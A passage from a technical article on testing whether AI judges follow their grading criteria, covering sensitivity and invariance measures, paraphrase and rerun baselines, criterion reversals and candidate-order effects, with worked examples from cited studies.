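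The annotators saw the two sentences in random order, along with the evidence, and didn't know which one was the edit. They had to quote the words that claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers measured agreement as the share of matching answers, averaged over the three pairs of annotators. They set a minimum of 0.75 before collecting any data and dropped every type of edit that fell below it. Overall agreement was 0.852. Within the remaining types, an edit counted if at least two of the three annotators confirmed its intended effect.

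Annotators can agree that an edit failed, so high agreement does not show that it worked. One type of edit restated a single past observation as a general truth. The annotators agreed 85% of the time on these edits but confirmed only 26 of 45, because they often agreed that the edit had not enlarged the claim. Low agreement indicates that people understand the criterion differently. Agreement was only 0.40 for edits that added a short explanation of a term, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator thought that naming something more precisely changes the claim, and the other two usually did not. The instructions to annotators had not covered that case, so the researchers left these edits out.

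### Why a model should not decide the right verdict

A language model may share the judge's blind spots, so letting it decide what the verdict should be is risky, though much cheaper. If it does share them, the test measures whether the two models agree rather than whether the judge is right. Suppose 100 edits really do change the right verdict and the judge misses 40 of them, so its sensitivity is 60%. A second model screens the edits, overlooks 30 of the same 40 changes, and discards those 30 edits as having no effect. The judge now gets 60 of the remaining 70 right, and its sensitivity appears to be 86%. If the tester moves the 30 discarded edits into the test of invariance, the judge even gets credit for ignoring them.

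Using separate model families helps, but models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. Ludwick and Hsiao validated their tests by majority vote over three answers from GPT-5.2, which reduces random errors but not consistent misreadings. Their ranking of 11 judges by how often each passed their tests of faithfulness to a source had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a ranking based on human labels. This is good evidence that the tests can distinguish better judges from worse ones on that criterion, but it doesn't show that the failure rates are right, since errors that affect all judges equally wouldn't change the ranking.

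Some tests don't require an opinion about which answer should win, because simple arithmetic or a lookup determines it. In Uyar's biographies, the rubric's weights determine the winner. Uyar's other task gives the judge a question, two candidate answers and an official answer key, then replaces the key so that the other candidate becomes correct. However, these tasks are more artificial than most grading.

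### When an edit changes too much

An edit that changes the intended property may also change others. Bagaria and colleagues tested a judge on pairs of medical replies, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote both replies, and the researchers checked them by hand. The two replies can easily differ in length or fluency, so the judge might change its verdict because of those differences rather than the criterion.

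Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that when a language model rewrites a positive film review as a negative one, it also tends to fix the typos. In *RATE*, they propose a way to correct for this when testing models that give each response a numerical score. They rewrite the text twice, from positive to negative and back to positive, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

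Suppose being positive adds 2 points to a review's score and being free of typos adds 1. A positive review with typos scores 5. Its negative rewrite also removes the typos, so it loses 2 points, gains 1, and scores 4. Comparing it directly with the original makes positivity seem worth only 1 point. The second rewrite is positive and free of typos, so it scores 6. The difference between the two rewrites is 2 points, the correct value for positivity.

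The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the intended change. Typo fixes probably meet the first condition, since a model is likely to make them in either direction. But it will probably lengthen an answer when asked to make it more helpful and shorten it when asked to make it less helpful, in which case the side effects don't cancel out. The correction also works only on averages, so it can't show whether the verdict on a particular response changed for the right reason.

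### Running both orders

When the judge has to choose between two responses, the tester should keep their order fixed while changing the criterion, then repeat every version of the test in the other order. Many judges favor the response in a particular position. If the order is fixed, a judge that always picks the first response never changes its verdict when the tester paraphrases the criterion, so it looks perfectly invariant. If the tester shuffles the order at random between the original run and the edited one, the same judge switches responses half the time and appears to have a sensitivity of 50%.

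*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) builds a counterfactual test from three versions of a rubric. Under the first, the judge must choose the better response. Under the second, it must reject any response with a material error, and under the third, it must check the evidence before choosing. Each judge runs each version with the responses in two orders, for six runs per item.

Uyar combines the two orders into one verdict. For each candidate, the score is

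score = ½ [log p(its label in the first order) + log p(its label in the second order)]

where p is the probability that the judge gives to "A" or "B", whichever label the candidate has in that order. The candidate with the higher score wins. A judge that looks only at position gives both candidates the same score, which Uyar records as a tie and counts as wrong. The combined verdict can still hide a disagreement, because a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other. For this reason, Uyar also reports how often the two orders gave different winners.

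### Sensitivity and invariance

After the runs, the tester compares verdicts before and after each edit. Chen and colleagues define two rates for this. In the notation of the first section, J(x, c) is the judge's verdict on response x under criterion c, and T(x, c) is the right verdict. Let e(x) be the edited response. The edit preserves the meaning if T(e(x), c) = T(x, c), and changes it if T(e(x), c) ≠ T(x, c). Then

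S = P[ J(e(x), c) = J(x, c) ] over meaning-preserving edits

R = P[ J(e(x), c) ≠ J(x, c) ] over meaning-changing edits

S is the invariance and R is the sensitivity. The same definitions work for edits to the criterion, with J(x, e(c)) in place of J(e(x), c). Both numbers depend on the responses and edits in the test. A sensitivity of 0.6 would be poor if the edits reversed the criterion, but might be fairly good if they changed one small word.

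Some sentences allow more edits than others, and this can skew the average. Suppose one sentence allows six edits, all of which the judge misses, and two other sentences allow one edit each, both of which it catches. Pooling the edits gives a sensitivity of 2/8, or 25%. To keep a few sentences from dominating the result, Chen and colleagues average within each sentence and then across sentences, which gives (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 67%.

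Neither rate is enough alone. A judge that answers yes to everything has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit would have S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the two rates doesn't help, because both judges would get 0.5.

More generally, suppose a judge changes its verdict with probability p after any edit, whether or not the edit changes the meaning. Then R = p and S = 1 − p, so R + S = 1. For example, a judge that flips a coin has R = S = 0.5. A sum well above 1 is evidence that the judge reacts more to changes in meaning than to changes in wording.

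Invariance and sensitivity also trade off against each other. Many judges give a numerical grade, which the tester turns into a verdict with a cutoff. If few grades fall near the cutoff, hardly any edit will push a response across it, so invariance is high and sensitivity is low. Moving the cutoff to where most of the grades are lowers invariance and raises sensitivity. Suppose judge P has invariance S = 0.70 and sensitivity R = 0.60, while judge Q has S = 0.95 and R = 0.45. P appears more sensitive, but it also changes its verdict after 30% of the harmless edits. If moving Q's cutoff gives it S = 0.70 and R = 0.80, Q is clearly better at the same level of invariance.

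Chen and colleagues therefore ask every judge for a grade, apply the cutoff themselves and compare sensitivity only where invariance is at least 0.90. This matches the judges' invariance only approximately, because a judge whose grades cluster on a few values has few usable cutoffs (one judge had only two). The judges' invariance ranged from 0.906 to 0.979. Those at the upper end had to meet a stricter standard, which probably makes them look a little less sensitive than the others.

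### Testing a whole family of criteria

A judge can have perfect sensitivity and invariance and still always be wrong, like the one from the first section that mixes up "under 12 words" and "over 12 words". S and R measure only whether the verdict changed, so the tester also has to check the verdicts against the right answers.

Uyar does this with families of criteria. A family has one pair of responses and four versions of the criterion: the base version, two paraphrases of it and a reversal that makes the other response the winner. The judge passes the family only if all four verdicts are right. Uyar reports four measures:

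- **Base accuracy:** the share of families where the base verdict is right.
- **Sensitivity given a correct base:** of those families, the share where the verdict on the reversal is also right.
- **Invariance given a correct base:** of the same families, the share where the verdicts on both paraphrases are also right.
- **Family pass rate:** the share of all families where all four verdicts are right.

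Take an invented test with 100 families. The judge is right on the base version in 80. In 56 of those 80 it is also right on the reversal, and in 72 it is right on both paraphrases. It gets all four right in 50. The results are

base accuracy = 80/100 = 80%

sensitivity given a correct base = 56/80 = 70%

invariance given a correct base = 72/80 = 90%

family pass rate = 50/100 = 50%

The judge followed the criterion through all four versions in only half of the families, although a check of accuracy alone would give 80%. Of the 80 families it got right on that check, it failed at least one other version in 30. It failed the reversal in 80 − 56 = 24 families and at least one paraphrase in 80 − 72 = 8. These add up to 32, so it must have failed both in 2 families, only the reversal in 22, and only the paraphrases in 6. This judge's main weakness is that it doesn't react enough when the criterion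 changes.

Sensitivity is measured only on families where the judge got the base right, so that a judge doesn't get credit by accident. A judge that ignores the criterion makes the same choice on the base and the reversal, so it is right on the reversal whenever it was wrong on the base, much as the judge in the first section that favored accuracy was right on 60 pairs by luck. Since the same choice can't be right on both, its sensitivity given a correct base and its family pass rate are both 0.

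Larger families are harder to pass, so pass rates are comparable only between families of the same size. A judge with an independent 95% chance of being right on each version would pass about 81% of families with four versions but only 54% of families with twelve. Even with families of four, Uyar found that one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a base accuracy of 73% on the biographies but a pass rate of 22%.

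## How large must a shift be before it counts?

A verdict can change after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning. The judge might give a different verdict on a second run of the same prompt, or it might react to any rewording. The flip rate, the share of items whose verdict differs before and after an edit, is therefore hard to interpret until the tester knows how often verdicts change for these reasons.

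### Two baselines

The simpler baseline is to send the judge the identical prompt again and count how often its verdict changes. The stricter baseline is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes about as many words as the real edit.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show why the paraphrase is needed. They took 919 medical exam questions that ask for a diagnosis that shouldn't depend on the patient's gender, and swapped every gendered word. A small (8-billion-parameter) version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. It changed 14.1% of its answers when GPT-5.2 instead paraphrased one random sentence in each question, changing the same share of the text. The difference is about seven questions out of 919, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% by itself isn't good evidence of gender bias.

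A 70-billion-parameter version gave a different result, changing 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Gender therefore seemed to affect the larger model's answers slightly, but reporting only the 7.4% would have overstated that effect about fivefold.

### Why any edit is a compound treatment

Suppose the criterion is "the reply names a specific starting dose". Replacing "a" with "no" reverses the criterion but also adds a negation to the prompt, and a judge might react to the negation itself. The tester could have written "the reply leaves the starting dose unspecified", which means the same but might produce a different flip rate. Every edit therefore combines the intended change with the wording used to express it.

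The idea comes from research on cause and effect in medicine. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of an operation that several surgeons perform. "What would surgery do for this patient?" has a single answer only if it makes no difference which surgeon operates. They call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance. For a judge, the corresponding assumption is

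J(x, k) = J(x, k′)

for any two wordings k and k′ of the same criterion. This is perfect invariance, so the assumption fails for any judge that sometimes changes its verdict after a harmless rewording.

Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, show what goes wrong when the assumption fails. In a hypothetical study of whether cycling 30 miles a week causes weight loss, some participants ride on hills and others on flat ground. If some people would lose weight only on hills and others only on flat ground, the measured effect of cycling depends on how many people happened to get each route. Similarly, a flip rate from one wording of a reversed criterion may not hold for another.

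One remedy is to write the reversal in several ways and average the results. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who can't choose the surgeon may care most about the average result across surgeons. Similarly, a developer who could reasonably word a rule in several ways may care most about the average result across wordings. The other remedy, which Yang and colleagues use, is to measure the effect of a harmless change of wording and check whether the real edit has a larger effect.

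### Four ways to measure a shift

The flip rate is the easiest measure to understand, but it misses any shift that doesn't change the verdict. Suppose a judge returns "yes" or "no", whichever it assigns the higher probability. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the edit doesn't count as a flip, even though the probability of "no" has tripled from 0.05 to 0.15.

The excess flip rate is the flip rate minus the rerun disagreement. Weng and colleagues estimated rerun disagreement by running each prompt three times at temperature 0 and counting how many of the three pairs of verdicts differed. They decided in advance that an excess above 5 percentage points would matter in practice. Subtracting rerun disagreement can change which judge looks steadier. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 after harmless rewrites, but its excess was smaller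 because its verdicts also varied more across reruns.

This measure works best for harmless edits. When an edit should change the verdict, noise can also hide a correct change. For example, a judge might contradict itself on 6% of reruns, while reversing the criterion reverses its usual verdict on every response. It would then show a flip on only 94% of responses, and subtracting another 6 points would count the noise twice, leaving 88%.

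Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the judge's probabilities for each verdict before and after the edit, and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible verdicts. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For the shift from 0.95 to 0.85, M is 0.90 for yes and 0.10 for no. The first sum is 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.024, the second is about 0.018, and the JSD is about 0.021.

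JSD measures the size of a shift but not its direction. To measure direction, the tester can use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. The table compares the measures on three shifts.

| Probability of "yes" | Verdict flips? | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 0.52 to 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 | −0.16 |

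The only shift that registers as a flip is by far the smallest of the three.

To summarize direction over a whole test, Yang and colleagues fit a signed regression coefficient:

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the log-odds after the real edit minus the log-odds after the baseline edit, and dᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the edit. For a criterion edit, dᵢ can be +1 where the right verdict changes from no to yes and −1 where it changes from yes to no. A positive β then means that verdicts tend to move the right way. If there are equal numbers of +1 and −1 cases, a general push toward one answer cancels out. For example, if the word "no" in a reversed criterion lowered every log-odds by 1, the judge would move the right way on half the responses and the wrong way on the other half, and β would be 0.

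The meaning of a signed shift depends on which direction counts as positive. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* also estimates a signed shift in log-odds for each version of its rubric, but measures it toward the response originally labelled A. That coefficient can show that a stricter rubric favors A, but not whether A is the better response.

Calculating JSD or log-odds requires the judge's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Without them, the tester can run each prompt many times and use the share of yes verdicts to estimate the probability of a yes. Ten runs are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.90.

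### Testing the difference

A difference between the real edit and its baseline may still be luck. For JSD, Yang and colleagues use a paired t-test. For each item they calculate

Dᵢ = JSD(original, real edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

and then t = D̄ / (s/√n), where D̄ is the average of these differences, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of items. A large positive t means that the real edit moved the probabilities more than the paraphrase did. Pairing helps because borderline items tend to move after any edit, and each item serves as its own comparison.

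The difference between the two flip rates is tested with a bootstrap. A program draws n items at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference, doing this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is zero or negative, and the middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval.

The resampling program has to draw whole items, with all their edited versions. If a tester runs three rewrites on each of 200 responses, the 600 verdicts are not independent, and treating them as independent would usually make the interval too narrow. Weng and colleagues resample by item for this reason.

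The choice of measure also affects what a test can detect. Yang and colleagues simulated edits of known size and found that JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The difference was largest when a model gave the same answer to nearly every question, since its probabilities could change a lot without changing its answer.

### What survives the paraphrase baseline

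Yang and colleagues then applied these tests to an existing result. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains patient descriptions, edited to change the patient's gender or the text's style or format, and compares the decisions of medical language models with those of clinicians. Both judge whether each patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests. The original analysis concluded that gender and style influenced the models' decisions more than the clinicians'.

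The reanalysis used 100 descriptions and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. It tested four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colorful language such as exclamations. It compared each edit with a matched paraphrase on three questions and five measures, for a total of 120 tests across both models. Only 5 were significant after a correction for multiple testing, all of them for colorful language with the 8B model.

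The 120 tests are not fully independent, because all five measures use the same models' responses to the same prompts. The tests cover only 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 2 of which survived. With only 100 descriptions, the tests could also have missed modest effects.

The same experiment shows why reruns alone are not an adequate baseline. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed answers significantly more than rerunning the unchanged prompt did. In 12 of those 14, it did not change answers significantly more than the paraphrase did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop may come from differences between the two statistical tests, but a study with only a rerun baseline would have reported many more effects.

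The method can still find strong effects. As a check, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

A counterfactual test can also find a subtle bias if the measure includes the direction of the shift. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, asked for each person's profession, and swapped the gendered words. The swap changed Qwen3-32B's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But the regression coefficient was about −0.5, so making a biography female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. The p-value was far below 10⁻²⁰. The model usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other, so a shift of that size rarely changed its answer.

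This result is a reason for caution about another of their reanalyses, which used DiscrimEval, a benchmark that asks for yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. Changing the person from white to Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of answering yes by 1.00 on average, yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly different effect from a paraphrase. Those tests measured only the size of the shifts, so the null result does not rule out a consistent bias. A paraphrase that moves answers up and down at random can produce shifts as large as those from a demographic change that moves most answers in one direction.

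### From answering questions to judging

The models in these experiments were answering questions, not judging, so the figures don't measure how often an AI judge reacts to a paraphrase. But the same design can be applied directly to a criterion edit. The tester needs four runs for a reply that names a starting dose.

| Run | Criterion | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The reply names a specific starting dose" | Yes |
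| Rerun | The same | Yes |
| Matched paraphrase | "The reply names a specific initial dose" | Yes |
| Reversal | "The reply names no specific starting dose" | No |

The paraphrase and the reversal each change one word. Here the tester hopes to find an effect above the baseline, whereas in the medical experiments a gender effect above the baseline would be a fault.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used matched controls in *What Proves You Wrong*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro compared research proposals. They planted a realistic flaw in one part of a proposal, such as the outcome that would prove it wrong. As a control, they made a harmless sham edit in a similar style. The judge called a tie in all 120 comparisons involving sham edits. Its preference for the undamaged proposal, after subtracting that baseline, was 0.621 (95% interval 0.567 to 0.679), where 0 would mean no effect beyond the sham.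 This is good evidence that the judge noticed the flaws themselves. Allowing ties probably helped keep the baseline clean, since the judge never had to choose between equally good proposals.

A control can also overturn an explanation. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether old and new versions of a judge scored the same research proposals differently because they knew different things. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal changed the gap between their scores only slightly, and giving them irrelevant facts in the same format had a similar effect. Zhang and Yang therefore attributed the small change to the format. They also report that, without such controls, three of their effects would have looked stronger than they were.

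A non-significant result doesn't by itself show that there is no effect, because the test may have been too small to detect one. They therefore also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. It ruled out an effect of the facts' content as large as 0.174 standard deviations.

### A worked case

Suppose a tester runs a judge on 200 responses, then reverses the criterion so that the correct verdict on every response changes. The reversal flips 30% of the judge's verdicts, a matched paraphrase flips 12%, and a rerun flips 6%.

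The excess flip rate is 30 − 6 = 24 points for the reversal and 12 − 6 = 6 points for the paraphrase. The reversal's flip rate is 30 − 12 = 18 points higher than the paraphrase's. In the terms of the previous section, sensitivity is 0.30 and invariance is 0.88. Their sum is 1.18, which exceeds 1 by the same 18 points.

To find the uncertainty, the tester has to know how far the flips overlap. Say that 14 responses flip after both edits, 46 only after the reversal and 10 only after the paraphrase. The standard error of the difference is

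√(46 + 10 − (46 − 10)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.035

and the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 25 points. The tester may claim that reversing the criterion affects this judge more than rewording it does, at least for these two wordings.

The 6-point difference between the paraphrase and the rerun is less certain. If 4 responses flip in both, its interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, which is some evidence that the judge reacts to wording. With 50 responses and the same percentages, the interval would be about twice as wide and include zero.

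The tester cannot conclude that the judge follows its criterion, because the judge kept its original verdict on 70% of responses when it should have changed all of them. A highly significant result would not change this, since significance shows that an effect exists, not that it is large enough. The tester also cannot pick out 18% of the responses as the ones where meaning decided the verdict. That figure is the difference between two totals, and any particular flip could have come from noise, wording or meaning.

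### Is a paraphrase an arbitrary baseline?

A skeptic could object that the height of the bar depends on which harmless edit is chosen, and the medical experiments support this. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of a description's tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), the smaller Llama model changed 6% of its answers about managing at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. They also tried adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, uncertain and colorful language had many more significant effects.

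Yang and colleagues reply that the choice of baseline depends on the analysis, as with control conditions in any experiment. They prefer a paraphrase because any prompt can be reworded and the amount of change can be matched, but they call it only one possible choice. Their main claim is that an effect must be compared with some reference. They also concede that a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly. That would raise the baseline and hide real effects, so failing to exceed it doesn't prove that an edit has no effect.

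The reply justifies having a baseline but doesn't show that this one is right. Matching the number of words is a crude way to match two edits, and it was not always possible. For edits that changed more than a fifth of a description, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and the rest changed too little. The gender results are more secure because 98% of those paraphrases matched, and the gender edits also had no larger effect than the added sentence.

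For a criterion edit, the tester can make the control resemble the reversal in more than length. To test whether the judge reacts to negation, for example, the tester could use the control "the reply does not leave the starting dose unspecified". It contains a negation but means the same as the original, so the right verdict is still yes. If the judge switches to no both here and after the real reversal, it may be reacting to the negation, though it may also have trouble with a clumsy sentence. The result depends less on the choice of control if the tester uses several and reports how much more the reversal shifts the verdicts than each control does.

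## What happens when a criterion is reversed or given a new weight?

Bagaria and colleagues reversed criteria from HealthBench and found that their judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a small open model from 2024), usually gave the same verdict. They sampled 1,000 conversations with replies by two other small models, Gemma and LLaMA, and had Mistral-7B rewrite one criterion for each conversation to require the opposite. The judge then graded the same reply under both versions. Its verdict changed on 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of LLaMA's, though they had expected it to change on all of them.

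### Replies that meet neither version

Reversing a criterion changes the right verdict for every reply only when the two versions are contradictories, meaning that each reply meets exactly one of them. "The reply states the dose" and "the reply does not state the dose" are contradictories. "The reply recommends the drug" and "the reply recommends against the drug" are contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. A reply that never mentions the drug meets neither, so the right verdict is "not met" both times.

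Replies that don't mention the drug therefore distort the result in the same way as the faulty edits described earlier. If 60 of 100 replies don't mention it, a perfect judge would seem to fail 60% of the time.

Someone reversing a criterion can easily write a contrary by accident, so that a response can fail both the original and the reversed version. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, trained a reward model (a model that scores responses during training) on written principles, some of which they replaced with negative versions. Their principle of concision asks a response to address the task efficiently and succinctly, while the negative version asks it to avoid addressing the task directly. A long-winded answer that eventually addresses the task satisfies neither version.

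Criteria with two parts have a similar problem. One example from Bagaria and colleagues requires a reply to name a standard second-line drug class and a correct initial dose. The negation of this criterion is that the reply gets at least one of the two wrong or leaves it out. If a model instead reverses each part separately, requiring the reply to name neither, a reply with the right class and no dose fails both the original criterion and the reversed one.

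Bagaria and colleagues write that they checked by hand whether Mistral's reversals reversed the meaning. They don't report how many they inspected or rejected, or whether the inspectors agreed, and they don't separate contradictories from contraries. Someone checking only that the new criterion looks like the opposite of the old one would probably accept both kinds. The counts in their appendix suggest that the distinction matters a great deal.

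| Verdicts under the two versions | Gemma's replies | LLaMA's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 168 | 322 |
| "Met" both times | 8 | 31 |
| "Not met" both times | 824 | 646 |

No reply can meet both a criterion and its opposite, so a judge that answers "met" both times has made an error, whichever kind of reversal was used. This happened on only 0.8% of Gemma's replies and 3.1% of LLaMA's. In almost all the other apparent failures, the judge answered "not met" both times. That is correct when the reply doesn't address the subject of the criterion and the reversed criterion is a contrary, meaning that a reply can fail to meet both versions.

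If all 824 of those cases were correct, the judge changed its verdict on 168 of the 176 Gemma replies where it should have, or 95%. If none were correct, the rate is the published 16.8%. The same calculation for LLaMA's replies gives a range of 32% to 91%. I doubt the true rate is near the top of either range, but I can't narrow the ranges with these data.

Silent replies may account for a large part of it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a language model to sort HealthBench's criteria and found that, by weight, 76.1% of them reward a reply for containing something. Replies from small models probably leave many of those things out. The judge found the original criterion unmet in at least 867 of Gemma's 1,000 replies.

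Another possibility is that the judge tends to answer "no" whatever the question. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found this habit in four models, three of them from the Qwen3.5 family. When the question was whether an action was wise, they answered yes 15% to 20% of the time. When the wording was reversed, they still answered yes only 9% to 26% of the time, with one exception at 43%. Bagaria's judge is from an older generation of Qwen models, and it doesn't seem to have had such a strong habit. In a second experiment, where half the replies were supposed to meet the criterion, it answered "met" 49% of the time. (It could still have been reluctant to accept a criterion with a negation in it, which the second experiment did not test.)

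A tester can avoid the ambiguity by using only contradictories as reversals. If some reversals have to be contraries, people can mark in advance the replies that meet neither the original criterion nor its reversal, and the tester can count those as cases where the verdict should stay the same.

### Reversing the reply instead

The second experiment kept the criterion fixed. For each of 500 conversations, Mistral-7B wrote one reply to meet the criterion and another to violate it, and the judge graded each separately. In 186 of the 493 valid pairs (37.7%), the judge accepted the reply written to meet the criterion and rejected the other. It did the opposite in 88 pairs, accepted both replies in 107 and rejected both in 112.

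This result is harder to explain away, because the problem of contraries doesn't arise with only one criterion. The judge accepted 293 of the 493 replies that should have met the criterion (59%) and 195 of the 493 that should have violated it (40%). It got 37.7% of pairs right, a little better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each reply.

A judge that can barely tell whether a reply meets a criterion will also do badly when the criterion is reversed, even if its verdict depends closely on the criterion. Part of the low score in the first experiment may therefore come from the judge's poor reading of medical text.

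Mistral-7B may also have written some bad replies, and Bagaria and colleagues again don't report how many they found faulty. They ran their models at temperature 1 and never ran the same prompt twice, so some of the 88 changes in the wrong direction and some of the 186 in the right direction are probably noise.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the reply. The main one was PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on medical papers. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "met" and on "not met", so always guessing the more common verdict scores 0.5. The judge gave "not met" more often to longer criteria and to those containing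 words such as "fails" and "not".

This doesn't show that the judge decides from the criterion's wording, because a perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable too. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most replies to a worried patient probably recommend seeing a doctor, and few name the correct starting dose of a second-line drug. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the result, which is why they ran the reversals. A more direct check would be to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts for the same replies. If it predicted those equally well, its success in predicting the judge's verdicts would be no reason to doubt the judge.

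### Two true biographies and a new set of weights

Changing a rubric's weights avoids the problem of silent replies, because the judge has to choose one of two responses. Uyar tested this with the criterion families described earlier. In BioRubric, the task with two true biographies, each pair differs in one notable work, award or field taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The reversal changes which fact earns more points.

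QA-Key, the task with a swapped answer key, is easier. Its questions are about a person's birth or death, or a country's capital or currency. Uyar tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models from 2024, on 600 families for each task. Sensitivity and invariance in the table cover only families where the base verdict was right.

| Task and judge | Base accuracy | Sensitivity | Invariance | All four right |
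|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Key, Qwen | 100% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| QA-Key, Llama | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| BioRubric, Qwen | 78.3% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| BioRubric, Llama | 72.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 21.7% |

Both judges handle a swapped answer key almost perfectly, perhaps because they only need to find the answer that matches it. They do much worse when they have to work out which biography earns more points. The two have about the same base accuracy on BioRubric, but Qwen gets whole families right more than twice as often.

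Counts calculated from the percentages show that Qwen was right on the base version in 470 families. It failed the reversal in 122 of these and at least one paraphrase in 49, and no family failed both. Llama was right on the base version in 436 families. It failed the reversal in 249 of these and at least one paraphrase in 98, and 41 of those families failed both. Both judges therefore underreact to changed weights more often than they overreact to changed wording.

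A mild preference for one biography in each pair, regardless of the weights, would explain the lack of overlap for Qwen. If Qwen favors the base winner, a paraphrase won't change the verdict, and the reversal may not either. If it favors the other biography, the base verdict is close, so a paraphrase can change it and the reversal easily does.

Both judges have a sensitivity above zero, so neither ignores the weights completely. Llama got both the base version and the reversal right in 187 families. Some of these could be luck, but if its choices had changed at random, it would have been wrong on both versions as often as it was right on both. It was wrong on both in at most 164 families, because it was wrong on the base version in only 164. Its choices therefore changed in the right direction more often than in the wrong one.

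### What candidate order does to the verdict

The order of the biographies also affected the judges' verdicts. Swapping the order changed the winner in 29% of Qwen's BioRubric verdicts and 94% of Llama's. Llama chose whichever biography came first 92% of the time.

Uyar examined 50 BioRubric failures for each judge and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to candidate order. Another 15 of Qwen's and 3 of Llama's were failures to follow the criterion, and the rest were ties. Uyar counted failures that showed both problems as order effects, so 15 and 3 are minimums.

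A simple model shows how order can hide a criterion that the judge does use. Let c be how strongly the rubric pushes the judge toward the right biography, and p how strongly the judge is pulled toward whichever one comes first, both measured in log-odds. The log-odds of the right choice are then

c + p when the right biography comes first

c − p when it comes second

If p is larger than c, the judge picks whichever biography comes first. With c = 0.5 and p = 3, the two values are 3.5 and −2.5. The constant pull toward the first position cancels out when they are averaged, leaving 0.5, so the combined verdict is right even though the two orders disagree.

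But the pull can differ between the two orders. If it is 3 in one order and 4.2 in the other, the values are 3.5 and −3.7. Their average is −0.1, so the combined verdict is wrong. The criterion's effect is still 0.5, but a modest change in the much larger pull is enough to outweigh it.

A judge that ignores its criterion has c = 0, and averaging over more orders or runs can't help it. Llama's results fit a small positive c better. It can't apply the criterion stably, so reducing the pull of position or making it more even should improve its verdicts. In the family about Loretta Graziano Breuning, its verdicts in the two orders disagreed on all four versions. The combined verdict was wrong under both the base rubric and the reversal, so its choice changed with the weights but in the wrong direction.

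Order doesn't explain all of Qwen's failures. In the 184 BioRubric families where its choices were the same in both orders, its base accuracy was 21.7 points higher than the share of families it got entirely right. So in about 40 of those families, it got the base version right but failed the reversal or a paraphrase.

BioRubric may be especially prone to order effects because its two biographies are so alike. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared scores with forced choices for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points respectively on a 10-point scale, and many questions with almost no difference in score had high flip rates when the judge had to pick a winner. Order effects this large are probably rarer when one answer is excellent and the other is bad.

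Scoring responses one at a time removes the order of the candidates, but the criteria still come in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the score on a criterion depended on its place in the list in 58 of 60 tests. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for comparing two pieces of code, has the judge compare them on one criterion with the two pieces in both orders, and discards the verdict on that criterion if the winner changes. This removes unstable verdicts, but it would leave very few verdicts in a case like Llama's.

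### Telling the judge to follow the criterion

Uyar tried telling the judge more firmly to follow the criterion exactly. On BioRubric, this helped Qwen but hurt Llama.

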